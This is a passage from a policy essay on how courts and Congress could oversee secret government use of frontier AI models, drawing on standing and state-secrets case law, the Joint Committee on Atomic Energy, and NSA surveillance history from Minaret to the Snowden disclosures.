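The judges reviewed how the government had treated Anthropic as a supplier, but not how officials had used Claude. Anthropic could not have told them how Claude was used. One of its executives had asked a defence software vendor about Claude's part in a military operation. Michael listed such questioning among his reasons for distrusting the company, although Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Other suppliers may now hesitate to ask how the government uses their products.

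Suppose instead that an intelligence official used a frontier model to find a flaw in an opposition campaign's email server and then copied the campaign's messages. The campaign would have a much stronger complaint than Anthropic's, but it might never learn of the break-in. If it did suspect one, it would face several obstacles in court.

### Standing

To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly to secret surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a 2008 law that let the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They argued that the government would very likely intercept their calls and emails because they worked with people abroad.

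The Court rejected the case by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs relied on a "highly attenuated chain of possibilities". For the injury to occur, the government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, choose this law over its other powers, get the surveillance court's approval, intercept the contacts' communications and pick up the plaintiffs' own messages. The plaintiffs had spent money on travel to avoid being overheard, but Alito held that people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a speculative harm. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, writing that the interception was as likely as most future events that courts accept.

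A campaign that merely fears AI-assisted spying would probably lose for the same reason. Proof that the NSA had a powerful model would not help much, because it would not show that anyone used the model on the campaign. A leak can change the result. After Edward Snowden disclosed an order for Verizon's telephone records in 2013, an appeals court held that the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, had standing to sue.

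An opposition party might instead challenge the unequal access itself. In *Shays v. FEC* (2005) the D.C. Circuit let two members of Congress challenge campaign finance rules because, as candidates, they would have to compete in an illegally structured contest. A party could similarly argue that officials had unlawfully included its rival among the trusted partners. It would need to know who was on the list and identify a law the selection broke. A general complaint that the executive branch had the model first would be much weaker.

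### State secrets

Even a plaintiff with standing can be denied evidence, because the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold information from a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the crash of a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians who died asked for the accident report, the Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. If the judge finds a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets, the judge should not insist on reading it, even in private.

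The Air Force later declassified the report, which described poor maintenance and did not explain how the secret equipment worked. In 2005 an appeals court refused the families' attempt to reopen the case, reasoning that the report could still have revealed something useful about the aircraft. The case still shows the danger of accepting a secrecy claim without reading the document, since officials may be protecting themselves from embarrassment as well as the country from harm.

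Recent rulings have kept the state secrets privilege strong. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022) the Supreme Court blocked testimony about a CIA detention site in Poland that was already widely known. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022) three Muslim men from California said that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. The Court held unanimously that the privilege still applies even though surveillance law has a procedure for judges to examine secret evidence in private. In 2021 an appeals court found that the Wikimedia Foundation had enough evidence that the NSA was copying some of its communications to go to trial on standing, but dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

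The government could make the same argument about a model. The NSA's benchmark and results are classified, and its lawyers could say that confirming which model it used against which target would reveal its methods. They would have a harder time if the evidence came from the developer or from the campaign's servers, because the privilege covers the government's secrets, not everything related to them. But a court may still dismiss a case if the defence depends on secret facts.

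### The order's disclaimer and the missing legal standard

Under Section 5(c), a disclaimer that presidents put at the end of most modern orders, Executive Order 14409 creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. So a developer can't sue simply because a review ran past 30 days, and an organisation can't sue simply because officials left it off the partner list.

The disclaimer does not cancel rights that come from elsewhere. Trump's February 27 post gave Anthropic no rights either, but Lin could still stop agencies from carrying it out because it violated the First and Fifth Amendments. A party that could prove officials had excluded it because of its politics could make a similar constitutional claim.

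Claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging agencies in court, would be harder. They require a final decision with legal consequences. Lin found that Hegseth's post on X met this test because it threatened contractors with the loss of military business. The label "covered frontier model" by itself imposes no duty on a developer, so a court could find that applying it is not a reviewable decision. The act also excludes decisions that the law leaves entirely to an agency's discretion. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA director had dismissed an employee who disclosed that he was gay. The Supreme Court used the exclusion to reject part of the employee's suit but let his constitutional claims continue. The June order sets no criteria for trusted partners, so a judge would have little basis for reviewing a selection unless the plaintiff could point to the Constitution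 or another statute.

### A model that judges cannot test

Judges have no staff who can run a classified model and check what it does. This did not matter in the California case, because the department offered no evidence against Anthropic's account of how Claude worked. If the NSA held both the model and its test results, the only witnesses who knew how the model behaved might work for the defendant.

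Courts can appoint their own experts, but those experts and most court staff need security clearances, and the executive branch decides who gets them. Federal judges don't need clearances. An expert would also have to test the version of the model the agency used, with the same instructions and tools, because the public version might refuse the request. Even a good test would show only what the model could do. To find out whether an official had used it on a campaign's server, a judge would need the agency's logs, and a lawyer without technical training can read a log of targets and dates.

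Courts' access to ordinary AI tools can also depend on the executive branch. In August 2025 Anthropic and GSA announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government, including the judiciary. Six months later, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform because of Trump's post and restored them only after Lin's injunction.

### How courts already handle secret evidence

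The obstacles are serious, but judges regularly deal with classified information. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the judge in a criminal case holds a closed hearing to decide what secret evidence the defence needs. The government may then offer an unclassified summary or admit the relevant facts instead of disclosing the evidence itself. If it refuses to disclose something essential and the substitute is inadequate, the judge can dismiss the charge. This works because a prosecutor who keeps too much secret may lose the case, but in a civil suit against an agency, secrecy usually helps the agency.

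The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court offers another approach. Its 11 judges, all from ordinary federal trial courts, review certain surveillance in secret, usually after hearing only from the government. Since 2015 they have been able to call on outsiders with security clearances, including technical experts. The court's rules require the government to explain a new surveillance technique before asking to use it. That rule should apply if the NSA wanted to use a frontier model to break into accounts under the court's supervision. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that searches messages the agency already holds. The court has no role in most of the NSA's collection abroad. It has also approved bulk collection of Americans' telephone records in the past, which shows that secret review can fail.

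Courts outside this system have also limited what the government can do with a security label. When the D.C. Circuit reviews the designation of a foreign group as a terrorist organisation, it can read the secret evidence, while the group sees the unclassified part and replies to it. In August 2026 the same court applied the duty to give notice in the case of Hesai, a Chinese company that the Defense Department had labelled a Chinese military company. It sent the decision back to the department but left the label in place. This kind of review survived Anthropic's loss a month later. The majority examined the department's evidence and the words of the statute, and Thayer, who supports the government, agrees with Lin that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

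Judges can also act within the lead times seen in 2026. Lin blocked the government's actions 17 days after Anthropic sued, less than the 30 days of pre-release access in the June order. She could do so because the company knew at once what had happened to it. Targets of secret surveillance may not know, so ordinary wiretap law requires judges to notify the people named in a wiretap order, normally within 90 days after the surveillance ends. A similar duty for AI-assisted intrusions would give a campaign the knowledge and evidence it needs to sue, although judges can postpone notice, and 90 days may be too long if the election is in November.

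## Atomic secrets and the congressional committee that shared them, 1946 to 1977

Congress had to decide once before what to do about a secret technology that only the executive branch possessed. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. During those four years, Congress moved the bomb from the Army to a civilian agency and gave a committee of 18 of its members a legal right to know what the agency was doing. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, thought it was probably the most powerful in the history of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*.

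### The law of 1946

The Army ran the wartime bomb project, and very few legislators knew about it. Officials hid its costs in the budgets of several agencies, and the chairmen of four committees approved the money. After the war, the War Department drafted a bill that would have let serving military officers run atomic energy. President Harry Truman supported it at first but came to have doubts, partly because it limited his power to dismiss the people in charge. On August 1, 1946, he instead signed a bill by Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat.

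The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred every atomic weapon to a new Atomic Energy Commission, which would also own all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium. The Senate had to confirm the commission's five civilian members, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission had to consult a committee of Army and Navy representatives on military matters, and a military officer would run its weapons division.

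The act also created a new kind of secret called restricted data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided it could safely publish. Unlike ordinary classified information, this data was secret from the moment it existed, even if it came from outside the government and no official had declared it secret, so lawyers call it "born secret". On a literal reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would have created a government secret. Anyone who passed on such data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

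Congress wrote this rule itself, so the secrecy did not rest only on the president's power to classify. In the same law, Congress gave itself access through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each group. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", the phrase that now appears in the law on the intelligence committees. The committee could subpoena witnesses and documents, hire its own experts and use the staff and facilities of executive agencies. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to the committee.

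### The size of the stockpile

For the first few years the members did not use all of these rights. Neither they nor, at first, the president knew how many bombs there were. On April 3, 1947, officials briefed Truman on the stockpile. The number was left blank in the written report, and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, told Truman the figure aloud, which shocked him. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the country had about 13 bombs. None was assembled, and no competent team was available to assemble them.

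Almost two years later, on January 31, 1949, McMahon said in a speech in Detroit, "I do not myself know how many bombs we possess" (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). He had been on the joint committee from the start and had just become its chairman, and the law entitled the committee to that number. In the speech, he asked whether its members should request it, since each additional person who knew would make a leak more likely (*Address by Senator Brien McMahon before the Economic Club of Detroit*, 1949).

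He also doubted that knowing the number would help members who could not share it. He gave Michigan's two senators as an example. Arthur Vandenberg sat on the committee and Homer Ferguson did not, so Ferguson would have to rely on Vandenberg's word when voting on taxes and the size of the armed forces. Congress was then considering a defence budget of $15.6 billion, and McMahon complained that it had bought its atomic defences "sight unseen", without knowing whether the country had five bombs or five hundred.

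McMahon acknowledged that publishing the number would help rivals work out how much money and effort they needed to catch up. But he thought it might also prevent a war that an enemy started because it underestimated American strength. He did not choose between these arguments. His speech shows how a secret can help an administration in an ordinary budget debate, because officials can rely on a number that their opponents cannot check.

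The committee received other secrets. On July 27, 1949, the secretaries of state and defense and four of the five Atomic Energy Commissioners attended one of its top-secret sessions. The Department of State's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949) lists 11 committee members, including five Republicans, the opposition party under Truman. Members could also eventually learn the size of the stockpile. Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat who joined in 1971, learned through his committee work how many atomic weapons the military had and where it kept them.

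### From civilian to military custody

The armed services never accepted civilian custody. Officers wanted the bombs at hand in a crisis and argued that the people who would use a weapon had to practise handling and repairing it. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain and that civilian inspections helped scientists improve the designs.

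In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain and West Germany. The atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On July 21 Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to give the military custody of the stockpile. Truman refused, and three days later he publicly called custody of atomic weapons "the proper function of the civil authorities". Forrestal said Truman had told him he might reconsider, perhaps after the autumn elections.

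The commission's control weakened in practice before Truman changed his mind. By 1950 one storage depot, Site Baker, had 11 commission employees and about 500 military personnel. The military personnel inspected and maintained the weapons under the commission's supervision, so no one could still plausibly say they lacked the skill.

After the Korean War began in June 1950, Truman let the armed services store bombs without their nuclear components in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. The commission kept the nuclear components in the United States, ready to be flown out in an emergency. In April 1951 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a small number of complete weapons. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, heard of the request and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided to approve it by the time the two men met on April 6.

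Truman did not need the approval of the commission or Congress to transfer weapons to the armed forces. The 1946 act allowed the president to order the commission to deliver them, as the Defense Department's general counsel had confirmed in 1950. The commissioners were hard to dismiss, but they kept custody of the bombs only as long as the president wanted. The joint committee's right to information did not let it stop a transfer.

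In 1959 the Defense Department gained full custody of the weapons that the government had sent to Army, Navy and Air Force storage sites. The department's history dates final custody to 1966 and 1967. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the military still could not use the weapons without direct or delegated authority from the president. Officials sometimes enforced such limits with hardware. In 1969 state National Guard units ran more than half of the air defences of the continental United States, including missiles with nuclear warheads. Guard members could not have custody of the warheads because they did not work for the Defense Department, so a federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warheads.

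### Why officials kept the committee informed

The committee became much more active in late 1949, around the time of the Soviet test, and pressed a cautious commission to expand its programmes. Hewlett and Duncan's official history, *Atomic Shield*, describes a "military-Congressional alliance" in the months before Truman decided on January 31, 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb.

*Public Law 703* (1954) rewrote the act and required the Defense Department, as well as the civilian commission, to keep the committee informed of its atomic work. A right to information from the commission alone would have become much less useful as the commission handed the bombs over to the military. The law also required any other agency to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy.

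The committee also had enough staff to understand what officials told it. It employed about 20 people at a time, while most committees could have only four professional and six clerical staff. It held hearings on the president's nominees to the commission. John McCone became the commission's chairman in 1958 only after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how the commission should work.

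From 1951 the commission had to submit any plan to share restricted data with another country to the committee, then wait until Congress had been in session for 30 days before acting on it. Congress later extended this rule to other agreements and contracts, which gave the committee a chance to block them. The commission consulted the committee early, so the committee often got what it wanted without using this veto. Since the *Chadha* ruling, Congress can no longer give a committee such a veto.

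Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953, withheld some information from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy because he thought disclosure would compromise his confidential advice to President Dwight Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat who chaired the committee for part of that period, fought him for years. Strauss declined another term in 1958. When Eisenhower then chose him as commerce secretary, Anderson led the opposition and the Senate rejected him. An official who kept the committee uninformed could therefore lose a later appointment, but that depended on Anderson being willing to fight and having the votes.

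The party opposing the president often chaired the committee, as Republicans did under Truman in 1947 and 1948 and Democrats did for most of Eisenhower's presidency. The limit on party seats would have protected the opposition's access even when the president's party had a majority. In 2004 the Congressional Research Service noted that the intelligence committees had the same right to information as the atomic committee and asked whether they used it as effectively. The atomic committee's record suggests that the wording of this right matters less than the staff, the votes and the members' willingness to ask.

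### What it cost the rest of Congress

Members of Congress outside the joint committee depended on it for information about atomic weapons. Symington had learned nothing about the size of the stockpile in 18 years on the Armed Services Committee. He joined the joint committee after the military refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it stored the weapons overseas. From 1954 the joint committee could classify its own information, which let it keep secrets from other committees as the executive branch did.

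The committee sent the House and Senate identical reports on its bills, and the two chambers seldom amended the bills. Only four of the commission's annual spending bills from 1958 to 1977 needed negotiations between the House and Senate, and the negotiators came from the joint committee itself. Green and Rosenthal found that Congress had fewer ideas to choose from than usual. The committee and the executive branch settled many important questions in private.

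In 1974 Congress passed a bill requiring the committee's members to report to their chambers every year on nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Commission did not object, but it thought the public hearings and the information it already gave the committee were enough. Symington's experience suggests they were not, because information that reached the committee's 18 members did not necessarily reach the other 517 members of Congress.

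The committee was also too close to the programme it oversaw. Its members wanted nuclear power and nuclear weapons to succeed, which helped them get results but made them less useful as critics. Representative Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of whether the committee or the commission made policy. Symington was shocked by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear programme and won the committee's support for submarines and ships costing billions of dollars. Green and Rosenthal thought the country would almost certainly have spent much less on atomic energy under ordinary committees.

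People also used control over atomic secrets in a domestic political dispute. In 1953 William Borden, the committee's former staff director, wrote to the FBI that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Oppenheimer had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and had advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which Borden and Strauss supported. In 1954 the commission, with Strauss as chairman, withdrew his clearance. He could still speak in public, but he could no longer read the secret material he needed to advise the government or challenge its claims. The case shows that committee staff, like officials, can misuse access to secrets.

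### Abolition

The 1954 act had shifted the emphasis from weapons to civilian nuclear power. The commission then had to both promote reactors and regulate their safety, which critics saw as a conflict of interest. By the early 1970s some of the committee's own members shared the public's concern about safety and nuclear waste, while others wanted to turn the committee into a general energy committee. The committee had been most effective when its members agreed, so these divisions weakened it.

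In 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that split the Atomic Energy Commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an energy research agency. The House gave oversight of civilian nuclear energy to a committee other than the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Other critics said it listened only to the nuclear lobby and had done too little to stop the spread of nuclear technology. House Democrats stripped the joint committee of much of its power in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August.

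Congress kept the requirement that agencies inform it, but divided the oversight among several committees. The joint committee's files went to the committees with authority over their subjects, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, and the energy secretary and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to keep the relevant committees "fully and currently informed". This ended one committee's monopoly but left no committee with authority over the whole subject. In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks suggested a joint intelligence committee modeled on the atomic one. The Senate changed its oversight rules that October without creating one.

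## NSA surveillance from Project Minaret to the Snowden disclosures

Congress gave itself a legal right to be informed about atomic weapons in 1946, but it had no similar right over electronic surveillance when Truman created the NSA in 1952. He did so in a Top Secret directive, and further secret directives set out the agency's powers. According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the agency's general counsel told Senate investigators in 1976 that no statute limited its interception of signals. He also said the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not protect Americans' international messages when the agency was seeking foreign intelligence. The committee, a temporary Senate body led by the Idaho Democrat Frank Church, investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976.

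### The watch lists

The NSA chooses which intercepted messages to read partly by searching for names on what it called watch lists. Most of the names were always foreign. In the early 1960s the Americans on the lists were mainly people who dealt with Cuba or might threaten the president. On October 20, 1967, General William Yarborough, the Army's intelligence chief, asked the NSA to look for foreign influence on "peace" and "Black Power" groups. A senior NSA official later called the request "unprecedented".

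The FBI and other agencies supplied the names. Over the next six years the lists included about 1,200 Americans and American groups, roughly 950 of them at the FBI's request. A separate list of suspected drug traffickers had another 450. Schwarz (1975), the committee's chief counsel, told the Pentagon that agencies had added names very casually, sometimes by telephone. His examples included the boxer Muhammad Ali, the actor Donald Sutherland and the whole women's liberation movement.

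Listing one person or group also exposed many others, because the NSA might intercept any message that mentioned the name. It picked up a message about a senator's wife, a magazine correspondent's report from Southeast Asia and a Vietnam War supporter's invitations to speakers for a rally. Between 1969 and 1973 the lists produced about 2,000 reports. The committee found no evidence in them of significant foreign support for domestic dissidents, and an FBI official said the bureau had got little of value. General Lew Allen, the NSA's director, said the agency's work had prevented a major terrorist act and stopped some large drug shipments.

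In July 1969 the NSA gave the programme a charter and a code name, Minaret. One stated aim was to "restrict the knowledge" that the NSA was collecting this information. The programme's reports no longer carried the agency's name or a serial number, and the NSA asked some recipients to destroy or return them within two weeks. It did not take these precautions even with its most sensitive foreign intelligence. The committee concluded that the agency was hiding its part in work outside its normal mission.

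At least two attorneys general and two defence secretaries knew in general terms that the NSA was monitoring Americans, and none of them stopped it. The board that set the intelligence agencies' priorities never discussed putting Americans on the lists.

The NSA also read telegrams under Operation Shamrock, which began in August 1945. Three telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international messages, and by the early 1970s analysts were reading about 150,000 a month. In June 1948 officials told the chairmen of the House and Senate judiciary committees about the arrangement and asked for a law that would permit it. The Senate committee approved a bill in a closed session, but the Defense Department did not want a debate on the Senate floor, and the bill went no further. Shamrock continued without such a law until 1975.

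### How the lists came to an end

No court ever ruled on the watch lists, but the risk of a ruling helped end them. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security. The next year, prosecutors in a criminal case had to disclose that the government had intercepted some of the defendants' messages. The government dropped the case to avoid describing the lists.

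Henry Petersen, a senior Justice Department official, learned of the programme through that case and took his concerns to Attorney General Elliot Richardson. Clarence Kelley, the FBI's director, argued that the NSA was not conducting electronic surveillance because it did not know whom it might pick up. This was hard to believe, since the FBI had supplied hundreds of the names. In October 1973 Richardson told the NSA that the lists were legally questionable and asked it to stop sending the information to the FBI and the Secret Service. Allen had already suspended the reports in August, soon after he became the NSA's director, and he closed the programme that autumn. But the closure was only an administrative decision, and the committee warned that a later president could order the NSA to start again.

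### The files on Senators Church and Baker

Many accounts say that the NSA put Church and Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican who served on his committee, on a watch list. The claim comes from the NSA's official history, which the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, obtained and publicised in 2013.

Burr (2017), in *National Security Agency Tracking of U.S. Citizens*, uses later releases to show that the history's writers had confused the watch lists with a separate set of biographical files. The NSA kept these files on people whose names came up in intercepted messages, so that analysts could identify someone from a misspelled or incomplete name. They covered about 73,000 Americans, including Church, Baker and the actor Gregory Peck. Keeping a file on a senator whom foreign diplomats discuss is a much smaller intrusion than searching for his messages.

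The files could still have been misused. Schwarz's draft outline said that other agencies could easily get into them and that a CIA employee had worked there without NSA supervision for at least two years. The NSA replied that it had restricted access. The NSA destroyed the files in 1973 or 1974, officially to save space, and the official who ran them said he did not know why his superior had ordered it. So nobody can now check who read a senator's file or why. The committee never disclosed that the files existed, and the public learned about them decades after Church left office.

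### The committee's inquiry and the law of 1978

Church's investigators had trouble getting information even though they had the Senate's authority. In July 1975 the NSA told them that Shamrock was so sensitive that it would brief only Church and John Tower, the committee's senior Republican. No briefing followed immediately, and the staff got their first detailed account in September, after newspapers had reported parts of the story. President Ford objected to publication, but the committee's majority voted to disclose the programme, and Church read a report on it aloud in public that November. According to Britt Snider, a lawyer on the committee's staff whom Burr quotes, no other congressional committee has overruled a president in this way. In March 1976, when the final report was almost at the printer, the NSA produced a file on Shamrock that it said a junior employee had been keeping.

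The committee called for a law that would define and limit the NSA's work. Congress never passed a full charter for the agency, but it created the permanent intelligence committees. In 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a surveillance court and required a warrant from it for most national security wiretaps inside the United States. A president who wanted a program like Minaret would then have to persuade a judge, get the law changed or ignore it.

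### The programme that began in 2001

On October 4, 2001, less than a month after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to conduct surveillance without approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The agency could intercept international calls and emails when one party was in the United States and officials suspected a link to al-Qaeda. It could also collect records of telephone calls and emails in bulk, including those of people who were not suspected of anything. Bush renewed the order about every 45 days.

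One Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the early legal opinions supporting the NSA's warrantless surveillance program. In late 2003, the NSA's inspector general and acting general counsel asked to read the legal analysis, but Vice President Dick Cheney's counsel refused. The two officials were responsible for keeping the agency within the law, yet they could not check the reasoning it relied on.

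The White House did tell some people outside the executive branch.

| Date | Who was told | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| October 25, 2001 | The four senior members of the intelligence committees | A spoken briefing |
| January and May 2002 | The surveillance court's presiding judge, then her or his successor | A briefing, with no case to decide |
| July 17, 2003 | The four senior members of the intelligence committees | A spoken briefing with Cheney |
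| March 10, 2004 | The Gang of Eight | An emergency meeting about the Justice Department's objections |
| January 2006 | The rest of the surveillance court | A briefing, after the press had revealed the programme |
| May 2006 | All members of both intelligence committees | A classified briefing |

The inspectors general of five agencies and departments counted 17 briefings for Congress before the press revealed the programme in December 2005. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director for most of that time, told the inspectors general that nobody at the briefings had ever suggested stopping the programme.

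After the briefing in July 2003, Jay Rockefeller, the West Virginia Democrat who was vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected in a handwritten letter to Cheney. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He put a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms and released it when the programme became public.

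Pat Roberts, the Kansas Republican who chaired the committee, was unimpressed, saying that senators have powerful tools for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Rockefeller could have demanded a meeting of the full committee, opposed the agency's budget or tried to call a secret session of the Senate. But each would have required him to tell colleagues something he had promised to keep secret, and his party was in the minority. He also did not know enough to be sure he was right. The administration could say it had informed him without having to answer his questions.

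The spoken briefings also left room for disagreement about what had been said. Bob Graham, the Florida Democrat who chaired the committee in 2001, later said that nobody had told him the NSA would intercept Americans' conversations without warrants. Hayden and Cheney maintained that the briefings were complete. An outsider cannot easily settle the matter, because no staff were present and members had no document they could keep.

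The strongest resistance came from inside the executive branch. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that part of the programme was unlawful, and James Comey, who was acting as attorney general, refused to certify it. Two White House officials then asked the attorney general, John Ashcroft, who was seriously ill in hospital, and he refused too. Bush renewed the programme anyway, with the White House counsel signing in place of the attorney general. He changed it only after learning that Comey, the FBI director and several others were ready to resign. Officials and Democratic legislators still disagree about whether the Gang of Eight agreed at a meeting that week that the programme should continue.

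### Telephone records and James Clapper's answer

The surveillance court took over authorizing the bulk collection of telephone records in May 2006. A judge ordered companies to hand over the records of essentially all their customers' calls, which showed the numbers, times and durations but not what people said. The order relied on section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which let the FBI obtain items "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court renewed the order about every 90 days, but until 2013 it published no opinion explaining why every American's calls were relevant.

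Judges could enforce the order's conditions only if the government told them what it was doing. Analysts were supposed to search the records only for numbers they had good reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department admitted that the NSA had been checking incoming records every day against a list of almost 18,000 numbers, about nine in ten of which did not meet that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this central safeguard had "never functioned effectively". The agency explained that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. For several months afterward, Walton required the agency to get the court's approval for individual searches. A secret court can therefore discipline an agency, but this court took almost three years to learn of the problem.

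Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Both times the administration prepared a classified paper on the programme for members to read in a secure room. But in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee held briefings instead of passing the offer on to the rest of the House, which included dozens of new members. Many representatives voted to extend the law without knowing how the government was using it.

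Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk but could not say so publicly. At a public hearing on March 12, 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then added, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question the day before, and his staff asked for a correction afterwards. Clapper did not publicly correct his answer until after newspapers published a court order for Verizon's phone records that June, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked.

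Clapper first said that he had answered in the "least untruthful" way he could. He later apologised to the committee, called the answer "clearly erroneous" and said that he had not been thinking of section 215. Nobody prosecuted him. The episode shows how secrecy can defeat a well-informed overseer, since the committee's members had been told the truth in private but could not contradict a false answer in public.

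### The findings of 2014 and the law of 2015

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent five-member agency, could read the classified files. In January 2014 it reported that it had not found "a single instance" in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. It examined the 12 cases that officials offered as successes. The records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect in only one of them. He was a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Three of the five members also concluded that the programme had no proper legal basis and should end.

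Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued that the programme would be worth having if it worked even once. That is a fair argument about rare disasters, but it would justify almost any collection. In July 2014 the board found that another programme that Snowden had exposed, which targets foreigners abroad with the help of American companies, was valuable and mostly lawful, although parts of it came close to the constitutional limit.

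In May 2015 the appeals court that had let the American Civil Liberties Union sue ruled that section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. The government argued that Congress had accepted its interpretation by renewing the law. The judges disagreed, because the public and many legislators had not known of that interpretation. Under this reasoning, letting legislators read a classified paper in a locked room may not be enough to show that Congress agreed to a secret programme.

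The court did not immediately stop the collection, because Congress was already debating it. On June 2, 2015, President Barack Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection. The telephone companies then kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to get those linked to a particular number. In 2018 the NSA deleted all the records it had collected under the law, because it had no right to receive some of them. It later shut the program down, and the legal authority for it expired in 2020.

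These reforms support an optimistic view of American institutions, but they followed leaks. The 2005 newspaper story led to court supervision of the interceptions and to a new law in 2008, and the 2013 disclosures led to the lawsuit and the FREEDOM Act. Exposure did not always restrain surveillance, since the 2008 law legalised much of what Bush had ordered in secret and protected the telephone companies from lawsuits over their help.

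### The CIA's search of Senate computers

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA insisted that committee staff read the agency's documents in a building it controlled in northern Virginia, on computers it supplied, with a separate area that CIA employees were not supposed to enter. In 2010 staff noticed that about 900 documents or pages had disappeared. Dianne Feinstein, the California Democrat who chaired the committee, said the CIA first denied removing them and then blamed its contractors.

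The staff also found an internal CIA review that supported their criticisms. In January 2014 CIA director John Brennan told Feinstein that his employees had searched the committee's computers to find out how the staff had got the review. The CIA's acting general counsel asked the Justice Department to consider whether Senate staff had committed a crime. He had previously been a lawyer in the part of the agency that ran the interrogations, and according to Feinstein his name appeared more than 1,600 times in the committee's study.

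When Feinstein described this on the Senate floor in March, Brennan said that suggestions of CIA hacking were "beyond the scope of reason". In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, that some had read staff emails and that the criminal complaint had no factual basis. Brennan apologised. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody, and a review board that Brennan had appointed recommended no punishment.

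The CIA could search the Senate Intelligence Committee's files without advanced technology because it owned the computers the committee used. The committee depended on the agency it was investigating for its office, network and documents, and the agency used that position to defend itself. The committee's oversight still survived. Feinstein could expose the search because she had a Senate seat and a constitutional right to speak in the Senate, and the committee published the summary of its interrogation report in December 2014.

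### Political targeting and secret overreach

Minaret targeted people for their politics, many of them lawful protesters. The FBI used the NSA's reports to pursue activists while running covert operations against the same movements. A 1970 White House memorandum described much of the NSA's information as "particularly useful to the White House". But the Church Committee did not find that anyone used the watch lists against a rival candidate. The clearest example of surveillance for electoral advantage in its findings came from the FBI. In 1964 agents needed only ordinary wiretaps, informers and a willing director to monitor Martin Luther King and other civil rights activists at the Democratic convention and pass political information to President Lyndon Johnson's aides.

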